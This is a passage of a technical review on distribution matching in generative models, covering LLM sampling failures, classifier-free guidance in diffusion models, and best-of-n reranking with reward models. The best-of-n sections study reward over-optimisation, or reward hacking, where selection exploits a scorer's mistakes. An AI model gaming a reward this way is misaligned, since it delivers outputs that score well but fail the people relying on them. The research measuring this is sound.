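*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) directly tested whether a model follows requested proportions. When asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of cases. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of cases. When asked to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it chose A every time.

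In another request, the model was told to choose option 1 half the time and option 5 the other half, and never options 2, 3 or 4. It always chose option 1, which met the pointwise requirement to avoid options 2, 3 and 4 but not the distributional requirement to split its choices evenly.

Raising the temperature can't fix this. In some tasks, the log-probabilities of the two leading answers differed by 14 nats. Sampling at temperature T divides that gap by T, and a 70/30 split requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 nats. T would have to be about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

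When Jang and colleagues asked the model to write out the distribution instead of sampling from it repeatedly, the average share of probability in the wrong place fell from 52% to 3%. That test was easy, since the prompt already stated the proportions. In a harder test, the model had to estimate how Americans had answered 100 survey questions. It put 22% of the probability in the wrong place when it wrote out the distribution of answers, and 46% when it simulated 100 people one at a time. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the questions between calls reduced the 46% to 36%.

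If a set of stated probabilities describes a distribution well, a program can produce good samples by drawing from them with a random number generator. This works for a survey question with five answers. A user who wants varied tunes could draw the key and tempo this way and put them in the prompt, but any variety among tunes with the same key and tempo would still have to come from the model.

### Whether steerability and matching go together

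Spectrum Tuning improved both steering by example and the match to target distributions, and instruction tuning worsened both. The two changed together partly because of how Sorensen and colleagues measure steerability. A model gets low loss on the next output only if it assigns the right probabilities given the examples, so their loss test for steerability also tests matching, with a different distribution each time. In the example of the two kinds of village, a model must predict close to 68% after one minor tune to get a low loss.

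A model can respond to an instruction without matching the distribution it asks for. GPT-4o always chose A when Jang and colleagues asked for A 70% of the time, and always chose B when they swapped the proportions. Instruction-tuned models are also better than base models at producing valid answers from a description, but worse at matching distributions. Dierking and colleagues likewise treat a narrow default and a loss of steerability as separate failures, since a model can favour one view by default and still adopt another on request.

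Even reliable steering can change more than the user asked for. Chang and colleagues tried to improve their prompts for rewriting texts, but unwanted changes to other attributes remained a problem.

The trade-off between following instructions and matching the target may be partly reversible. When Sorensen and colleagues started Spectrum Tuning from instruction-tuned models, the average divergence from the target fell to 0.069, the same as when they started from base models, and the number of different valid answers was only slightly lower. They leave open whether the same model can also be the best at giving a single good reply in a chat. They suggest that if it can't, developers may need a separate specialised model for each purpose, or ways to combine the models when they are used.

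## What does guidance do to the range of images a model produces?

An image generator that had learned its labels perfectly would sample from the conditional target, producing every kind of goldfinch in its proper proportion. Real generators fall short, and Lu notes that their plain conditional samples often don't match the request well enough. Most current image generators therefore use guidance, which exaggerates the influence of the label at each step of generation. Guidance makes images clearer and closer to the request but narrows their range.

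### How guidance works

Guidance acts on the score, ∇ log p(x), which is the gradient of the log-probability of an image x. The score points in the direction of change that raises the image's probability fastest. For a single number x that follows a bell curve with mean m and variance v, the score is (m − x)/v, so it points towards the mean and is stronger when x is far from the mean or the curve is narrow.

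A diffusion model learns the score of its corpus at every noise level, because predicting the noise in a picture is equivalent to predicting the score, up to a known factor. Each step from noise to picture follows the score at the current noise level.

By Bayes' rule, p(x|c) = p(x) p(c|x) / p(c), where c is the label. Taking logarithms and then gradients removes p(c), which doesn't depend on the image:

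∇ log p(x|c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c|x).

The last term is the direction in which a classifier becomes more certain of the label. Dhariwal and Nichol, who introduced classifier guidance in 2021, multiplied it by a strength w:

guided score = ∇ log p(x) + w ∇ log p(c|x).

At strength 0 the label has no effect, at strength 1 the formula gives the plain conditional model, and higher strengths exaggerate the label's effect. Researchers number the strength differently, but here 1 always means the plain conditional model.

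Classifier guidance needs a separate classifier that can handle noisy images. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) removed that need by using Bayes' rule a second time. The classifier term equals the conditional score minus the unconditional one, so

guided score = ∇ log p(x) + w [ ∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x) ].

A single network can supply both scores. During training, the program sometimes replaces the label with an empty one. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (Buzzard, 2025) describes a text generator trained with empty labels in about 10% of cases. At each step of generation, the network makes one prediction with the label and one without. The program then moves from the unlabelled prediction towards the labelled one and continues past it.

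Suppose that brightness, measured from its average, follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 across all pictures, and one with the same mean and a variance of 1 across pictures of goldfinches. For a picture with brightness 1, the unconditional score is −0.5 and the conditional score is −1. At strength 3, the guided score is −0.5 + 3 × (−0.5) = −2. This is the score for a bell curve with a variance of 0.5, half that of real goldfinch pictures.

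### The distribution guidance is supposed to sample

The guided score is the exact score of a tilted distribution,

p_w(x) ∝ p(x) p(c|x)^w ∝ p(x|c)^w p(x)^(1−w),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Many descriptions of guidance say that it samples from this distribution. Suppose a corpus contains three equally common types of image, and a classifier assigns them to the requested class with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The table shows the share of each type in the tilted distribution.

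| Probability of the class | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 33% | 22% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 17% | 3% | 0.4% |

The column for strength 1 shows the conditional target. Images of the last type belong in that target, because 30% of them carry the label in the corpus. At strength 3 they nearly disappear, only because many similar images carry a different label.

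Like the tilts applied to the folk tunes, this tilt is the smallest change that reaches its average, which here is the average log-probability of the label. At strength 3, the tilted distribution is 0.16 nats from the conditional target. If guidance actually sampled from this distribution, users would know exactly how far they had moved from that target to get a clearer image.

### Why the sampler misses its target

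The formula for the tilted distribution describes clean images, but the program follows the score through noisy ones. To sample from the tilted distribution, it would need the score of that distribution with noise added. Guidance instead adds noise to the conditional and unconditional distributions separately and then tilts the result. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, stress that adding noise and tilting do not commute, so their order matters.

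In the brightness example, the tilted distribution at strength 3 has a variance of 0.5, and adding noise with a variance of 1 raises it to 1.5. Adding the noise first raises the two original variances from 1 and 2 to 2 and 3, and tilting then gives a variance of 1/(3/2 − 2/3) = 1.2. Guidance uses this second order, so it pulls the brightness towards the mean as if the variance were 1.2 instead of 1.5. The pull is too strong at every noise level above zero.

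The errors accumulate, and the result depends on the sampler. DDPM, the original method, adds a little new noise at every step, while DDIM adds none after the start. With many small steps, the final variances of brightness are as follows.

| Strength | Tilted distribution | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

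Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, used a counterexample with bell curves to prove that neither sampler produces the tilted distribution and that the two differ from each other. They also showed that, when the sampler adds fresh noise and takes very small steps, guidance is equivalent to alternating between removing noise as the plain conditional model would and sharpening the still noisy image towards a tilted distribution.

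At strength 1 there is no such error, because Bayes' rule holds at every noise level. The program adds noise in the same way whatever the label, so a conditional model and an unconditional model with a classifier should agree if training is perfect. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, doubt that the error is absent at strength 1, because the two behaved differently when they trained and compared them. Those differences more likely come from errors in the trained networks.

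### Where guided samples end up

Chidambaram and colleagues studied a case in which the tilt should have no effect. Two classes occupy separate ranges of values, so a classifier gives every clean image a probability of 1 for its class. Raising 1 to any power leaves it at 1, so the tilted distribution equals the conditional target at every positive strength. Yet they proved that, as the strength grows, nearly all guided samples move to the edge of the requested class farthest from the other class.

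The drift occurs because noise blurs the two classes into each other. A classifier is then more certain about images farther from the other class, and guidance moves samples in that direction. Zhao and Schwing observed the same movement away from the class boundary in experiments with one-dimensional data. They also found that a poor classifier steers many samples into the wrong class.

When the classes are bell curves, which have no edge, samples keep moving outwards as guidance gets stronger. For two curves centred on −1 and 1, Chidambaram and colleagues proved that a guided sample almost always lies beyond about √w when the guidance strength w is large. They also showed why strong guidance distorts images. When a class does have an edge, a strongly guided sample swings past it before returning. Training images are scarce beyond the edge, so the network's score can be wrong there, and the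 sample may never return. However small the network's average error, some strength is high enough for this to happen. They suggest using the highest strength at which samples don't yet swing out and return.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived an exact formula for samplers that add no fresh noise. The sampled distribution is the tilted one multiplied by

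exp( −½ w(w − 1) G(x) ),

and then rescaled. G(x) adds up the squared gap between the conditional and unconditional scores along the path that leads to image x, with each moment weighted by how fast the noise level is changing. Images whose paths cross regions where the label matters a lot become rarer. The factor w(w − 1) is zero at strengths 0 and 1, but it is 6 at strength 3 and 72 at strength 9.

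One test of the formula used ten points spaced evenly around a circle. Under the requested label, each of four neighbouring points was twice as likely as each of the other six. A correct tilt would favour those four and keep them equally common. With ordinary guidance, the least common of the four appeared 0.67 times as often as the most common at strength 3, and 0.10 times as often at strength 9, where the two outer points, which border the less likely ones, nearly vanished. In 200,000 samples per setting, the observed shares differed from the formula's predictions by about 1 to 2% in total.

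Jiang and Ma's formula still requires following the path of every image. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, found a more explicit solution for a special case. They treat the images that fit a label as several clusters, each a bell curve, at equal distances from a common centre. The unconditional model is a single bell curve at that centre. They chose this simpler shape, even though the full corpus is more varied than any one class, because unconditional samples from real models look much worse than conditional ones, which suggests that the unconditional network captures only a coarse outline.

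In this case, guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre, and the variance within each cluster, by w. This magnifies the features that distinguish the cluster. To sample the magnified clusters in full, the program would have to start from noise with w times the usual variance. Because it starts from ordinary noise, it produces too few images that need an extreme starting point and too many that are close to the image it would produce from zero noise.

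If the data form two clusters centred on −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, guidance at strength 3 magnifies them into clusters centred on −9 and 9. Extreme starting noise is rare, so the samples fall closer to zero than this, and the positive ones have a median of about 8.1. The samples vary less relative to the size of the feature, and a typical one lies about five standard deviations beyond the centre of the original cluster. In images, the same exaggeration can appear as garish colours and overdrawn details.

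Pfrommer and colleagues proved that the concentration has a limit, because the factor that favours the central image never becomes narrower than an original cluster, however high the guidance strength. Chidambaram and colleagues instead describe variety within a class as falling towards zero. The two results rest on different assumptions about the shape of the data, and real images fit neither exactly. Pfrommer and colleagues call their unconditional distribution unrealistic because it is no wider than a single cluster.

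They then looked for the effects in large image models. For prompts that allow two clear outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right, they generated images from 512 noise samples at guidance strengths from 1 to 12. As the strength rose, more images showed the outcome that the model produces from nearly featureless noise, though some still showed the other outcome at 12. Their main chart shows the five prompts with the largest shifts, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it usually is.

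### The measured trade-off

FID is usually best at low guidance strengths, while the Inception Score keeps rising as guidance gets stronger. A model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, had its best FID, 3.21, at a strength of about 1.3 in *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (2024). The difference between the two measures makes sense because only FID compares the generated images with real ones.

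Precision and recall measure image quality and variety separately. *Acceleration of Diffusion Language Model through Discrete Average Generator* (2026) measured both on ImageNet for a fast generator that learns from guided samples. Each increase in guidance strength from 1.5 to 5 raised precision and lowered recall. The strength with the best FID was 3 with four generation steps (FID 7.81) and 1.5 with eight (FID 6.90). When more steps have already made the images sharper, strong guidance reduces variety and improves quality little.

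Guidance sometimes only worsens FID. In Zhao and Schwing's test of a strong model of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, FID rose from 1.85 without guidance to 5.10 at strength 1.75 and 16.34 at strength 4.

Models that generate images from captions usually run at higher guidance strengths. Jiang and Ma tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, on 1,000 captions of real photographs. They used a CLIP score to measure how well the images matched their captions, and measured variety by estimating how many distinct images there were among 16 made from the same caption.

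| Strength | FID | Match to caption | Colour saturation | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.4 | 30.2 | 0.21 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 67.7 | 31.3 | 0.26 | 5.4 |
| 11 | 68.7 | 31.4 | 0.32 | 5.2 |
| 15 | 71.6 | 31.3 | 0.38 | 5.3 |
| 23 | 82.3 | 30.6 | 0.47 | 5.7 |
| Real photographs | – | 30.6 | 0.33 | – |

The FIDs are high partly because the test used few images and only eight generation steps, so they are useful only for comparing the settings. From strength 7 to strength 15, the generated images match their captions better than the real photographs do. Captions often describe real photographs only loosely, while guidance makes generated images follow their captions more closely. Jiang and Ma attribute the rise in measured variety at the highest strengths to distorted colours and broken shapes, which increase the measured differences between images, rather than to a recovery in variety.

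Text can show the same trade-off. Buzzard applied guidance to a diffusion model that paraphrases questions and found that strengths somewhat above 1 improved quality but made the paraphrases more alike. At higher strengths, quality dropped again.

### The case for guidance

If the conditional model were perfect, any strength above 1 would only move its output away from the corpus. The table shows that Stable Diffusion 1.5 is far from perfect. Its FID improves from 74.4 to 67.7 between strengths 3 and 7, even though variety falls. At strength 3, its images also match their captions slightly worse than real photographs do, and they score −0.50 for perceived quality, compared with 0.38 for the photographs. Similarly, according to Pfrommer and colleagues, early diffusion models produced worse images for a given label than the best GANs until researchers introduced guidance.

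Guidance helps because a model's worst images are often the ones for which a classifier gives the intended label the lowest probability. Suppose that 20% of a model's images for a label are garbled, and that a classifier gives the label a probability of 0.2 for the garbled images and 0.8 for the good ones. Raising the guidance strength from 1 to 3 multiplies each image's probability by the square of the classifier's probability. After rescaling, only 1.5% of the images in the tilted distribution are garbled. A temperature slightly below 1 can improve generated text for a similar reason.

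A picture of a goldfinch half hidden by leaves might also get a probability of 0.2, and guidance would remove it just as thoroughly. That loss hardly matters to someone who wants a single recognisable picture, but it matters much more to someone who uses thousands of generated pictures in place of real ones.

### Changing when guidance acts

Constant guidance affects some stages of generation much more than others. Jiang and Ma's formula weights each moment in proportion to how fast the noise level is changing, and in a standard set-up that rate is about 200 times higher at the noisy end than at the clean end. The noisy stage determines the layout and main colours, so constant guidance has its strongest effect at the stage where it does most to make compositions alike.

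One remedy is to guide only at intermediate noise levels. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024) reports that this improved FID from 2.49 to 1.84 with 16 generation steps and from 2.27 to 1.70 with 64. Extending guidance to high noise levels cut off part of the range of images and worsened FID. Within a suitable interval, guidance could safely be much stronger.

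Jiang and Ma instead vary the guidance strength smoothly, with a schedule that compensates for the changing noise rate and fades out at both ends. In the test with ten points on a circle, with a simpler version of the schedule, the least common of the four preferred points appeared 0.81 times as often as the most common, even at strength 9, compared with 0.10 times under constant guidance.

The gains on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were smaller. At strength 7 the schedule raised variety from 5.4 to 5.7 and left the FID almost unchanged, at 67.9. At strength 23 it lowered the FID from 82.3 to 74.5 and colour saturation from 0.47 to 0.33, the same as in real photographs. The schedule mainly prevents damage at strengths that few users need, and its best FID was no better than constant guidance's.

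In the same test, guidance in an interval did badly at high strengths, with an FID of 110.9 at strength 23. This is consistent with the earlier result because Jiang and Ma fixed the interval in advance and raised the strength inside it to keep the total amount of guidance the same. The method works best when developers tune both the interval and the strength to the model.

### Better starting noise

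Variety can also disappear because many noise samples lead to nearly the same picture. In *Initialization is Half the Battle*, Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026) traced this to starting points where the label has an especially strong effect, measured as the distance between the network's first predictions of the finished image with and without the label. Across 1,000 prompts, the strength of this effect had a moderate negative correlation with image variety (−0.4).

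One method adjusts the starting noise before generation begins. It moves the noise a small step in the direction that weakens the pull, shifts it slightly back towards zero, and adds a little fresh randomness. The last two changes keep the result close to ordinary noise, which the network can handle. One adjustment adds about 3% to the time. The tests used an older version of Stable Diffusion on ImageNet categories.

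| Method | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 0.503 | 16.70 |
| Better starting noise | 0.569 | 16.16 |
| Guidance in an interval | 0.564 | 15.53 |
| Both | 0.576 | 15.88 |

Better starting noise and guidance in an interval each recover about the same amount of recall, but combining them adds little more. The gains were also modest with the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. Among four images for the same prompt, the estimated number of distinct images rose from 1.80 to 1.86 with better starting noise, to 1.96 with guidance in an interval, and to 1.97 with both.

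For the prompt "Van Gogh painting", adjusting the starting noise makes copies of *The Starry Night* less frequent, which most users would welcome. But the method only avoids noise where the label strongly affects the model's prediction, and doesn't check how often each kind of picture occurs in the corpus. Making the adjustment ten times raised recall to 0.609 but worsened the FID to 17.02, slightly worse than under ordinary guidance.

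### Repairing images and correcting the sampler

Zhao and Schwing leave guidance as it is and repair the images afterwards. They train a second model to move each generated image towards a real one chosen from its nearest neighbours in the corpus. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the FID from 16.34 to 7.49 at strength 4, but raised it from 5.10 to 5.72 at strength 1.75. Both results are far worse than the 1.85 that the same model achieved with no guidance and no repair. The method is therefore useful mainly when a model needs strong guidance for some other reason. It also requires access to real images.

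In classifier guidance, the classifier often assigns the label a probability near 1 while the image is still half formed. Its gradient then vanishes, and the remaining steps receive little guidance. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, add a penalty that discourages this early overconfidence. On ImageNet, their best version improved the FID from 2.19 to 2.13 and recall from 0.58 to 0.60. Dhariwal and Nichol's original method had an FID of 2.97 and a recall of 0.59, so recall has barely improved after years of refinement, although the FID has improved considerably.

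Other researchers have built samplers designed to draw from the tilted distribution itself. At strength 3, even a perfect one would produce the three types of image in shares of 75, 22 and 3%, whereas the conditional target is 50, 33 and 17%. Only strength 1 corresponds to the conditional target, and it gives good images only if the model is good enough without guidance, as the CIFAR-10 model was. Pfrommer and colleagues expect that guidance may become less useful as unconditional models improve, because in their account its benefits depend on how crude those models are.

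## What is gained and lost by generating many candidates and choosing one?

Guidance intervenes at every step of making an image, whereas reranking chooses among finished outputs. In best-of-n, a program draws n complete outputs from the unchanged model, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring one. The scorer can be a classifier, a reward model (a network that predicts which outputs people would prefer) or a user picking a favourite from a grid of images. The method needs no further training and works with almost any model, as the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. For diffusion models, *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) describes a version that draws n random starting noises and keeps the one whose finished image scores highest.

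### Choosing with a yes-or-no score

Let a faithful folk-tune model play n tunes, and let the program keep a minor one, picking at random if there are several. If all n are major, which happens with probability 0.8^n, it keeps a random major tune. The share of minor tunes it returns is therefore s = 1 − 0.8^n, and the output distribution moves by

s ln( s/0.2 ) + (1 − s) ln( (1 − s)/0.8 ).

| Candidates | Minor tunes returned | KL divergence, in nats | ln n − (n − 1)/n |
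|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.12 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 99% | 1.53 | 2.05 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 1.61 | 3.62 |

The last column shows a formula that many papers have used as the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their example, the model flips a fair coin n times and best-of-n chooses heads whenever one comes up. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

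For the folk tunes, the true KL divergence from the original model levels off at 1.61 nats, the divergence of the conditional target. Once the candidates are almost certain to include a minor tune, extra draws have little effect, because the program chooses at random among those that pass. For any given n, selection with a yes-or-no score multiplies the probability of every minor tune by the same factor. This produces a tilted distribution, so no other method could reach the same share of minor tunes with a smaller divergence.

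Best-of-10 fails to find a minor tune 11% of the time, but unlike rejection sampling, it never takes more than ten draws. Stopping at the first minor tune reduces the average to 4.5 draws without changing the distribution of the output.

### Choosing with a graded score

The formula is exact when every output has a different score and no output is likely to come up twice. Let u be the share of the model's outputs that score lower than a given output. For a random draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below u with probability u^n, so the highest of them has density n u^(n−1). Its KL divergence from a random draw is

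∫ n u^(n−1) ln( n u^(n−1) ) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1.

The same density gives the win rate, the probability that the chosen output scores higher than one fresh draw. This is the average of u, or n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest and n of them are candidates. Ties lower the win rate, so Beirami and colleagues also state n/(n + 1) as an upper bound. With the yes-or-no score for minor tunes, and ties counted as half a win, the win rate never exceeds 90%.

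The ranking also explains why the formula overstates the KL divergence when there are ties. Suppose each minor tune gets a random place in the top fifth of the ranking and each major tune gets a random place below that. Choosing the candidate with the highest place returns the same tunes as before, and the formula gives the exact KL divergence between the distributions of places before and after selection. But the listener hears only the tune, and discarding the place can lower the divergence but never raise it.

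According to Beirami and colleagues, the formula is accurate when the number of candidates times the probability of the chosen output is small. This is usually true for long texts, because the model seldom generates the same one twice. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers have most of the probability, the formula already gave too high a value with about 20 candidates.

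With a graded score, the output keeps narrowing as n grows. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Candidates | Win rate | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | KL divergence, in nats | Choices from the top 0.1% of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 2.51 | 3.62 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 5.91 | 63% |

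Most of the gain comes early. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 takes a hundred times as much work and raises the expected best score by 1.7 standard deviations. When a user chooses from a grid of four images, the chosen image beats a single ordinary sample at most 80% of the time by the user's own taste, and the choice moves the output distribution at most 0.64 nats from the model's original one.

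Even with a graded score, best-of-n diverges from the original model only slightly more than its win rate requires. Best-of-10 has a win rate of 90.9% and a divergence of 1.403 nats, while the lowest possible divergence for that win rate, achieved by a tilted distribution, is 1.398 nats. Drawing until an output lands in the top 18% gives the same win rate with only 5.5 draws on average, but raises the divergence to 1.70 nats. Beirami and colleagues also found in their examples that stopping at a threshold takes less computation than best-of-n but moves further from the original model.

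A graded score can also remove variety the user didn't ask to lose. Suppose 80% of the minor tunes in the corpus are slow, and a classifier that estimates the probability that a tune is minor always gives slow minor tunes a higher probability than fast ones. If the program keeps the tune with the highest probability, 92% of the minor tunes it returns are slow with ten candidates, and 98% with twenty. With a hundred candidates, fast minor tunes disappear. The program can avoid this by turning the probability into a yes-or-no score and choosing at random among the tunes that pass.

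*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes variety among the answers to one prompt from variety across a whole dataset. Choosing the better of two answers did not reduce variety across the dataset. The type/token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, rose slightly, from 0.1000 to 0.1034 in one test and from 0.1025 to 0.1056 in another. This is weak evidence about choosing from more than two answers, because best-of-2 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 0.19 nats from the original model, and the ratio doesn't measure whether the answers repeat the same ideas.

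### How selection exploits a scorer's mistakes

So far the score has measured exactly what the user wants. Suppose instead that one output in 1,000 is garbled and the scorer rates garbled outputs above all others. Then 1% of chosen outputs are garbled with ten candidates and 63% with a thousand, as the last column of the table shows. A test on random pairs of outputs would hardly reveal the problem, because only about one pair in 500 contains a garbled output and a normal one.

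Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. The score keeps rising with n while the quality it should measure stops rising and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large reward model in the role of the human judges. They used its preferences to train smaller scorers, selected answers with those, and checked the chosen answers against the large model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true gain followed

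d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the scorer. They fitted this curve to experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If a scorer's benefit peaked at 19 candidates (about 2 nats), it would fall to zero at about 8,100 candidates (8 nats). Larger scorers and more training data raised the true gain. Generating the answers with a larger model hardly changed the divergence at which the gain peaked.

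The same thing happens when the true score is whether the answer is correct. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, stored 512 answers per problem from each of three language models for 1,319 school maths problems. When a small reward model chose among them, the average score it gave the chosen answers rose with the number of candidates, but their accuracy peaked and then declined.

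*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models with 8,192 candidates per problem. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer, for ordinary best-of-n and for a more cautious method the paper proposes.

| Scorer, by number of parameters | School maths, best-of-n | School maths, cautious | Advanced maths, best-of-n | Advanced maths, cautious |
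|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

With the weakest scorer, choosing from 8,192 answers to a school problem gave a worse result than generating just one, but with the two strongest scorers it helped a great deal. The scorer mattered far more than the method. Many of the differences between methods are within the margin of error, and Huang and colleagues tuned the cautious method but not the number of answers generated.

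Image scorers have biases. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) notes that a scorer for beauty might favour an attractive picture that leaves out details of the prompt, while a scorer for matching the caption might favour a less attractive one. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) tries to limit the effect of such biases by searching in small steps around the best starting noise found so far, instead of comparing unrelated noise samples.

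### Scorers that can't tell candidates apart

A scorer can also be too weak to help much. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many developers would consider good enough. Yet choosing the highest-rated answer achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

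Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts got poor answers from every model, and GPT-5 rated all of those answers low, which raises the correlation but doesn't help choose among them. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different ratings, so two thirds of the pairs were tied and the program had to choose between the tied answers at random. Choosing at random doesn't worsen the match with the original model, but it gives the user no control.

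Asking GPT-5 directly which of two answers was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of improvement captured from 21% to 61%. The test used 7,000 pairs, some of them easy because one answer was deliberately bad. Landesberg adds that direct comparison did not always help in tests with four candidates.

### Is best-of-n the best way to select?

Huang and colleagues analysed how far best-of-n can fall short of a better model that one would like to imitate. Let C be the coverage coefficient. It is the average, over that model's outputs, of how many times likelier it makes each output than the original model does. For the conditional target of minor tunes, C is 5. Let ε be the scorer's typical error on ordinary outputs. Apart from constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

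C/n + ε√n.

As n grows, the first term shrinks because the candidates are more likely to include good outputs, while the second grows because they include more unusual outputs, where the scorer is least reliable. The two terms balance when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the scorer's error multiplies the best n by only about 1.6.

Their cautious method separates the two effects. It gives each candidate a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, or zero if the score falls below it, and draws a candidate according to these weights. Because the weights grow in proportion to the score and the scores have a maximum, no output's probability can rise by more than a fixed factor. Beyond a certain point, extra candidates make the calculation more accurate without making the selection more extreme. Huang and colleagues proved that the method achieves the best guarantee possible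 under their assumptions, and that ordinary best-of-n can't always do so.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion under different assumptions. Block also worked on the earlier paper. The new paper measures success by win rate instead of average quality, and the scorer's error by how often the scorer ranks two ordinary outputs in the wrong order. Multiplying every score by ten changes neither these measures nor which output best-of-n selects. Under these assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the earlier cautious method can do arbitrarily worse.

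Reward hacking still occurs when n is too large, so Sriraman and Block penalize the part of an output's probability that exceeds M times its original probability. If M were 20 and the limit were strict, garbled outputs that made up 0.1% of the original distribution could not exceed 2%, however many candidates the program drew. The two papers disagree about whether best-of-n is optimal mainly because they define success differently, but both find that it fails when n is too large.

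Another response is to keep ordinary best-of-n and choose n carefully. Schweisthal and colleagues do this using one answer per prompt, whose true quality someone has already checked. They weight each answer by the density n u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of the model's answers that it outscores. With ten candidates, an answer that outscores 95% of the model's answers gets a weight of 6.3, and one in the middle of the ranking gets 0.02. This lets them estimate the result for every n from the same checked answers. They then choose an n above 1 only if the data show an improvement with high confidence. In tests, this cautious rule led to fewer harmful choices than taking the n with the highest estimate.

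The estimates become imprecise for large n because few checked answers rank high enough to count. Even with 3,973 checked answers, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at n = 256 was 22 to 36 percentage points wide with the weaker scorer.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) instead adjusts the original model's temperature and combines several scorers, with weights calibrated to reduce reward hacking. This should help most when the scorers make different mistakes.

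Better scorers need more data, and the returns diminish quickly. As with the tilt towards high-quality tunes, K nats can raise the average of a bell-curve score by at most √(2K) standard deviations. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) add a second limit based on M, the number of human comparisons used to build the scorer. In their theory, the achievable gain grows like the square root of K or ln M, whichever is smaller.

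They tested this with up to 8,192 candidates and scorers trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), again with a large reward model in place of people. The best gain rose roughly as predicted. If it were exactly proportional to √(ln M), it would increase by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The data barely distinguish this curve from one that grows with ln M, but they clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M.

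### Cost and fidelity compared with prompting

A prompt changes the distribution before sampling, so the model needs to generate only one output. Best-of-n requires generating and scoring n outputs, and scoring can take a lot of compute. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* selected from 195 images per prompt. Each image took 0.8 seconds to generate and almost as long to score with the largest scorer, so one selection would take about five minutes if the program handled images one at a time. A smaller scorer was about 20 times faster and worked well for matching colours and other attributes to objects, but not for complex scenes.

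In return, the user knows more about the result. With an accurate yes-or-no score, the program can report when no candidate passed, and the passing outputs keep the same relative proportions they had before filtering. A prompt guarantees neither, and the prompts Chang and colleagues tried also changed attributes nobody had asked to change. A scorer can check for such side effects as well as the requested change, but fewer candidates pass with each added condition.

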